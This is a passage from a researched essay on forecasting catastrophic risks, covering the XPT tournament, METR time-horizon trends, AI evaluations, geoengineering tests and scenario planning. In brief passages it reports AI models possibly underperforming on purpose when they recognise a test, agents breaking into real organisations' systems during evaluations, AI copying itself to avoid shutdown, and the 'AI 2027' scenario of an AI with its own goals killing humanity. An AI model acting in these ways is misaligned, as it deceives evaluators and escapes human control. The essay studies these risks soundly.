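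The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. In the table, "catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures for each particular cause come from experts in that field.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
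| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The institute reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. For extinction, the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so the two gaps are almost the same when measured as ratios.

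The superforecasters' answers also illustrate Baum's argument about severity. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13 per cent), but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Which of the two is the greater danger therefore depends on how many deaths are being considered.

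Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Estimates based mainly on evidence about each technology would probably not be so strongly correlated, because evidence about viruses has little to do with evidence about software. General pessimism or optimism probably explains part of the correlation. These participants may also have shared a belief that bears on all three risks, such as a low opinion of governments in a crisis.

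The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The 6 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of what a typical virologist or computer scientist believes.

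The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Perhaps people think of numbers between 1 and 99 when they answer in percentages, and of lotteries when they answer in odds. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an answer by a factor of a thousand.

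### Months of argument and little movement

The organisers had hoped that the two sides would persuade each other, but few people changed their minds, even though the institute paid participants for being persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends. They suggest that people may instead look for support for what they already think when there is little risk of being proved embarrassingly wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

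Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on one forecast about pandemics. He said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Others wished for live conversation. If the format was the problem, a smaller group with more time and video calls should have made more progress.

The institute tried this in April and May 2023, in an experiment that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10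 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate contributed little to the worried group's shift. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of the language model GPT-4.

The 22 participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

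A forecaster who reasons consistently cannot expect a crux to raise or lower her estimate on average. In one of the report's examples, a participant puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring event before 2030. Her estimate would fall to 6.2 per cent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 per cent if it did not. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is still 25, so she can expect to learn something but not, on average, to move closer to the sceptics.

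The worried group and the sceptics disagreed less about what AI would eventually do than about how soon. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

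Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be just as dangerous to us. This is another example of the reference class problem, and 80 hours of discussion did not resolve it. The sceptics also put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

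The experiment is weak evidence about experts in general because it had only 22 volunteers, many of whom the project's funder had helped to find. Still, its findings make it harder to attribute the tournament's result to hasty reading or slow replies.

### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These questions covered weapons, energy and progress in AI, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

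Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
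| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised on all four. But the rapid improvement of large language models caused all of these results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

The forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so they did not underestimate progress in every technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

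The median of all forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. However, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The success of the no-change rule on such questions is no reason to use it for catastrophes.

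The institute had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest, so their forecasts can't yet settle the dispute. The scores cover only 38 questions, and most participants did about equally well, so the institute could easily have missed a real connection.

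AI's surprisingly fast progress still has some bearing on the superforecasters' low estimates. They said their figure for extinction caused by AI would more than quadruple if artificial general intelligence, or AI that transforms society, arrived by 2070. Someone who accepts that judgement, and now thinks arrival by 2070 is more likely than the superforecasters did in 2022, should raise the figure. The size of the increase depends on whether fast progress on exams and mathematics means that such AI is near.

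More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

### Scoring small probabilities

Tournament organisers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Anna gives a rare event a 1 per cent chance, Ben gives it 0.1 per cent, and it does not happen. Anna scores 0.0001 and Ben 0.000001. They also forecast an election, in which Anna gives the eventual winner a 70 per cent chance and Ben gives 60 per cent. Anna scores 0.09 and Ben 0.16. The gap between their scores is about 700 times as large for the election as for the rare event, so a good overall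 score mostly reflects accuracy on everyday questions.

A large set of rare-event questions would be a better test. Over 500 independent questions, a forecaster who gives each event a 1 per cent chance expects five to happen, while one who gives each a 0.1 per cent chance expects an average of 0.5. If none happened, the result would favour 0.1 per cent by about 92 to 1, because the chance of seeing no events is 61 per cent at the lower figure and only 0.7 per cent at the higher. The same result would favour 0.01 per cent over 0.1 per cent by only 1.6 to 1, so 500 questions could hardly separate those two estimates. Testing probabilities one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many questions.

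Nobody has 500 independent questions about rare global disasters that will have answers within a few years. Forecasts of extinction could not be scored if it happened, because nobody would be left to score them. If humanity reaches 2100, that will be practically no evidence for the superforecasters' 1 per cent estimate of extinction over the experts' 6 per cent, because the two estimates imply similar chances of survival, 99 and 94 per cent.

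In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports that probability, and the other does too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. It would take about a trillion questions to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

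Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on everyday events hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, the comparison would then need about 100,000 questions under either score, of which only about 1,000 would concern the rare events that matter. Overestimation of rare risks is therefore detectable in principle but not in practice, because nobody has even 1,000 suitable questions.

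Tetlock, who helped to organise the tournament, had anticipated these difficulties. Three months before it began, he and two colleagues published *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022). They wrote that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes too slowly and short-range questions that can stand in for the long-range ones are hard to find.

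Tetlock and Nassim Taleb have jointly argued that tournaments are also limited by their yes-or-no questions, because the harm from an event can be of almost any size. A "yes" to the tournament's question about catastrophes could mean the death of a tenth of humanity or of nine tenths. When the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, a forecaster could therefore be excellent at predicting whether a disaster will happen and still badly misjudge how much harm to expect. Asking about several death tolls, as the tournament did with catastrophe and extinction, reduces this problem but makes the probabilities smaller and harder to check.

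### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting the end of the world as an academic exercise, but they object to governments acting on the results. They give the example of a ban on making powerful AI models openly available. Such a ban would burden many people, and they hold that a democratic state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government therefore needs to be able to explain where the probability it acts on came from.

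Narayanan and Kapoor see only three possible bases for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction: past frequencies, theory and personal judgement. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no good reference class for extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can combine counts of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which varied enormously in the tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster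 and kills everyone by accident.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament's sample gives some evidence of this self-selection. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a defensible rule for politics, but listing biases in only one direction cannot show that the true risk is small.

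They also argue that scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to report numbers near the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. She would get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 in 300, although her middle value is 1 in 10,000. But the average is also the right number for her to act on, so the scoring rule has not inflated her estimate. If she were given a ticket chosen at random from three lotteries with those odds, her chance of winning would be about 1 in 300.

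Narayanan and Kapoor add that anyone who does use the forecasts should prefer those of the superforecasters, because earlier research found that superforecasters beat experts. The 2025 results weaken this advice, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI. The results fit better with their suggestion that forecasters concentrate on AI milestones, where people can check the answers and build a track record.

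Defenders of probability estimates reply that a government which refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Suppose a programme to prevent engineered pandemics costs as much as a health programme that would save 1,000 lives, and would cut by a tenth the chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million people. The prevention programme would save more lives on average if that chance is above 1 in 80,000 (1,000/(0.1 × 800,000,000)). A minister who chooses the health programme to save the most lives is behaving as if the chance were lower, even if she never states a figure. She may doubt that the prevention programme would work, but that doubt is also a probability, and stating both figures lets other people challenge them.

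Beard and colleagues likewise argue that setting priorities among risks, or trading one off against another, requires some estimate of their size. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, makes the more modest case that both groups may be wrong, but a published set of probabilities gives people a common starting point for explaining why they are more or less worried. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's forecasts as such a starting point to examine whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers. It calls the forecasts the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes but warns that they may not be correct.

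The reply is a good argument against refusing to think about probabilities at all, but it doesn't make any particular number reliable. It also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a policy would raise it.

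Precise probabilities can also be less informative than they seem, because people disagree about which ones are high. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered a 15 per cent chance of doom as a sign of her optimism. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 experiment, by contrast, called a 1 per cent risk high. One of them thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25 per cent chance, since both were "too damn high".

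Baum argues that the size of a risk matters only when it would change a decision. If a measure reduces the risk and has no drawbacks, governments should take it whatever the probability. In the pandemic example, an official who puts the risk at 3 per cent and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent would both fund the prevention programme, because both figures are far above 1 in 80,000. A much more expensive measure, such as halting a whole line of research, might be worthwhile at 3 per cent but not at 0.38 per cent, which are the median estimates the tournament's two groups gave for extinction caused by AI. Neither debate nor scoring has shown which estimate is closer to the truth.

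## Trend lines and tests of the technology itself

Forecasters who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still measure how fast a technology's abilities grow and observe how it behaves in trials. These measurements don't establish the risk, because a catastrophe also requires that someone use the technology and that the use do enormous harm. For example, a trend line of nuclear yields after 1945 would have shown how powerful the bombs were becoming, but not whether anyone would drop them.

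*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between AI's capability, its deployment and the transformation of society. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers checked and revised it. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, far less than the 69 years between these two dates.

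### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The best-known trend line in AI concerns the length of task that a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a person needs, the chance that the model succeeds is roughly

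P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model itself may need only a few minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

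Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If H₀ is today's horizon and d the doubling time in days, the horizon after n days should be

H = H₀ × 2^(n/d)

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the longest horizon, at 320 minutes. The estimated doubling time depended on the trend line's start date, and that choice makes a large difference when growth is projected over a year.

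| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time | Predicted horizon, November 2026 | Range from error in the starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |

The last column reflects METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5, which runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The predictions differ almost fivefold even though they use the same data. A longer record gives more data points but includes years when developers built models quite differently, much as the town's flood record included years before farmers drained the marshes.

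### Running out of hard tasks

The first check came about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, when Opus 4.6 was released. By then the slow line predicted a horizon of about 7 hours and the fast one about 9½. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, measured roughly 12 hours. In January she had expected the horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative. However, the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both lines' predictions.

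The tests had become too easy. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the others. When a model completes nearly everything, its score depends on a few failures on a few long tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. All three predictions in the table are above 16 hours, so the tests that produced the trend could not show which was right. This problem is common in AI. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release.

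Analysts can try to avoid the problem with an indirect measure. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index of its models' abilities to estimate that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate falls between the slow and fast predictions, but it can't confirm either because it is also an extrapolation. It assumes that the past relation between index scores and task length continues beyond the range where anyone has measured it.

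On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a revised set of tasks. In their title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities" as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

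Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a curve that did not assume each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. For AI models, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then took place within this easier range. This is a reason to doubt that the 89-day doubling will last, but it does not prove that the doubling will end.

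### When AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend line also means assuming that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace. This assumption may fail for AI because AI models now help to develop their successors.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be between 1.3 and 3. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little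 weight because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company equally.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The cause matters for extrapolation because a trend line fitted to earlier years will underestimate progress if AI itself is responsible. If higher spending is responsible, progress should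 slow when spending slows.

### From test scores to real work

Test tasks are tidier than most work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, and the people it times doing them are new to the project. METR has found that AI models score much lower when reviewers judge all of their work than when a program checks whether it runs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the AI agents used by the company's own researchers succeed. These agents are models that carry out a task over many steps. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring the training of a model and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished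 models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that benchmark trends badly mislead. He finds that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for impossible tasks and broken tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give a task length 33 times the 16-minute figure. Some of the difference comes from how task length is measured, since a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about threefold.

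Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't describe ordinary work. His choice of an 80 per cent success rate suits a company that needs reliable help, but it doesn't suit every danger. An attacker who can easily try again may need only a much lower rate. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. But attempts are often not independent. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, and repeating those would have gained nothing.

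### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial with people can measure something closer to the harm than any test of a model alone. Language models answer written biology questions well, which has led to fears that they could teach an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this fear in a laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices' tasks together resembled the steps of building a virus from genetic material.

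Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent) finished the core task. One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two rates, so the results are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by four fifths or nearly tripling it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

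The separate steps yielded more data, and the group with language models did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is also consistent with no benefit. The trial is good evidence that access to models with high scores on written questions did not make beginners competent virologists in 2025, but much weaker evidence that the models didn't help at all.

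The trial also doesn't settle anything about later models. When it began, the longest time horizon of any available model in METR's January table was about two hours. Opus 4.6, which appeared in the month Hong and colleagues published their results, had a time horizon of about twelve hours. Those figures are for software tasks, so only another trial could show how much better the newer models are at guiding a beginner through hands-on work. A randomised trial takes months to run and analyse, so when models change this quickly, its results will usually describe models that have already been replaced. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

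### What a failed test can rule out

When an AI model completes a dangerous task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, provided it did not cheat or remember the answer from its training. They learn much less when it fails. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one.

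In one set of computer security tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of a common type. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Treating the first result as the model's limit would have understated its ability by a factor of twenty.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing can work against human misuse if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out what a model can do. Testers may have access that criminals lack, such as to a version of the model without safety training. This advantage disappears if someone steals the model, and it is much smaller against a state with its own experts. They think the problem is worse for AI that acts on its own, since a model that recognised a test might deliberately perform badly.

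Many AI companies have planned to use an easier skill as a warning sign for a dangerous one that should appear later. If tests show that a model lacks the easier skill, they assume that a somewhat stronger model will be safe too. The plan fails if the two skills appear together, or if the dangerous one appears between two rounds of testing. As an invented example, suppose the easier skill appears at a horizon of 8 hours and the dangerous one at 32. The horizon would have to double twice to get from one to the other, which would take more than a year at the slow rate in METR's data and six months at the fast rate. A company that tests once a year would have enough warning at the slow rate but might have none at the fast rate.

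Barnett and Thiergart's argument that tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities is strongest for abilities that some easy improvement might unlock. A model that fails despite months of effort by skilled people with good tools is less worrying than one that fails a quick test, though neither failure proves that the model lacks the ability. Tests can also cause harm. In 2026, AI agents undergoing security evaluations broke into the systems of real organisations.

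### Testing a technology that acts on the whole planet

A geoengineering trial small enough to be safe may be too small to show anything. In *A Test for Geoengineering?*, Robock, Bunzl and colleagues (2010) argued that nobody can test how stratospheric aerosol injection (spraying reflective particles from aircraft) affects the climate without deploying it at full scale.

The first of their two reasons concerns the size of the particles. Engineers can test a nozzle on a small scale and measure the droplets it makes in clean air. But in a lasting programme, aircraft would spray into an existing cloud of particles, and some of the new material would collect on those particles and make them larger. Larger particles reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner. Someone would have to create the cloud to find out how large the particles grow, and it would spread round the world.

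The other reason is that the climate varies on its own. Suppose the world's average temperature moves up and down by about 0.1 degrees from year to year, and researchers compare n years of spraying with n years without it. The uncertainty in the difference is then 0.1 × √(2/n) degrees, and an effect should be at least twice that size to stand out clearly. Detecting a cooling of 0.1 degrees would therefore take eight years with spraying and eight without, while detecting 0.01 degrees would take 800 of each. Real tests would be harder, since the planet is warming anyway and neighbouring years resemble each other. Regional rainfall, on which harvests depend, also varies far more than global temperature.

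The June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines provided a partial substitute. It put about 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree over the following year. Early in 1992, before most of the cooling took place, a team led by James Hansen of NASA used a climate model to predict roughly that amount. The eruption tested the physics at full scale, and it is the best evidence that the method would cool the planet.

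But Pinatubo was a single pulse, and most of its particles had fallen out within two or three years. It couldn't show how big the particles would get if aircraft kept adding more. The oceans take decades to respond fully, so a brief cooling also shows little about how rain and winds would settle under a permanent haze. Pinatubo is also only one observation, and other weather patterns affected the climate in the same years.

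In *Can we test geoengineering?*, MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) calculated how a test's strength and length trade off against what it can measure. They concluded that a test weaker than full deployment could reveal part of the climate's response, although the long-term effects would still have to be extrapolated. Their reply weakens the claim that no test is possible. It also supports much of the reasoning behind that claim, because a useful test would have to be large, last for years and affect people in every country. Whether it counted as a test or as deployment would depend largely on what governments chose to call it.

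Actual field research is many orders of magnitude smaller. Harvard University spent years preparing to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon, met strong opposition, and ended the project in 2024 without releasing any. In May 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate, five of them with plans for small outdoor experiments. The only stratospheric experiment was to expose milligrams of mineral dust on a balloon and bring the dust back down. Stardust, a private company that raised $60 million later that year, planned flights from April 2026 that would keep its particles inside the aircraft. Experiments like these can show whether dust clumps together or reacts with other chemicals, but they can't test what millions of tonnes would do to the monsoon.

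### Rare behaviour at a large scale

AI developers have a similar problem of scale, but with far more data. A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then sell it to people who send billions. Behaviour that never appeared in the tests may then occur every day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory, as the engineers of the Dutch dykes did, to predict the worst cases from a small sample. They give every query a probability p that the model will respond in some harmful way. For most queries p is minute, but researchers can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, so they need not wait for the harmful answer to appear. They then look only at the queries with the highest values. If pₙ is the highest value to expect among n queries, the tail tends to follow

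log(1/pₙ) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from the test sample. Like a power law, this is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so researchers can extend it.

Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. If pₙ is the chance for the worst of n queries, the base-10 logarithm of 1/pₙ has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75 for ten times as many queries. A million queries is three more tenfold increases, so the logarithm should fall to 6 × 0.75³, or about 2.5, which gives the worst query a chance of roughly 1 in 340. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

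Jones and colleagues checked forecasts of this kind for several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, and found that they held up for up to a thousand times as many queries as the sample contained. The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as those in the test. This may be close enough to true of ordinary customers for a time, but people who want a harmful answer will change their wording until something works. If one of them finds a phrasing that succeeds half the time and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it the same day, making the worst query far more dangerous than forecast.

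## Scenarios, exercises and horizon scanning

Scenario planning, crisis exercises and horizon scanning can start before there is anything to measure or test, because the people who use them ask what could happen and set aside how likely it is. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, favour such methods over attempts to forecast the most likely or most dangerous future. People often ask the two which catastrophe to worry about most. They compare this to the story of Noah, who survived because he knew exactly which disaster was coming.

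### Building scenarios

A scenario is a story about how the future might unfold, and planners usually write several. Herman Kahn developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell later adapted it for business. Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund research on cooling the planet with reflective particles. In a common version of the method, its planners would:

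1. Fix the decision and a date to look ahead to, such as 2050.
2. List the forces that could change the outcome, such as emissions, crop failures and relations between the great powers.
3. Pick the two that matter most and are hardest to predict, perhaps the speed of warming and the willingness of governments to cooperate.
4. Combine the extremes of both to get four futures, and write a believable story for each. Where warming is fast and cooperation poor, one country might start spraying alone after its harvests fail.
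5. Check how the government's plan would fare in each future.
6. Choose early signs that would show which future is arriving.

Shell had the most famous success. In 1972 its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a possible sharp rise in the price of oil, so the company's managers had already considered one when it came the next year. One success is weak evidence, since companies rarely publicise scenarios that didn't help them. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that writers on the subject usually assert that the method works but rarely offer robust evidence. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and concluded that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy, for example when they contain irrelevant information or lack the support of the people who would have to act.

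*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio* projects 19 indicators up to 2075 under five catastrophe scenarios, including runaway AI and a world war. In this model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but three to five at once put it on a path towards extinction. The second result depends on the assumption that catastrophes amplify one another, and the model tracks economic decline, not deaths. Quantifying the scenarios makes the assumptions easier to criticise, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that several simultaneous disasters would end humanity.

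### Grading "AI 2027"

Most scenarios are too vague to check against later events. "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is an exception because it gives dates and figures. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading American company early in 2027 and speeds up AI research so much that, within about a year, AI is far better than the best people at every mental task. China steals the company's model, which intensifies the race between the two countries. Staff then find signs that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI uses a biological weapon to kill almost everyone. In the other, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, and people keep control of the AI.

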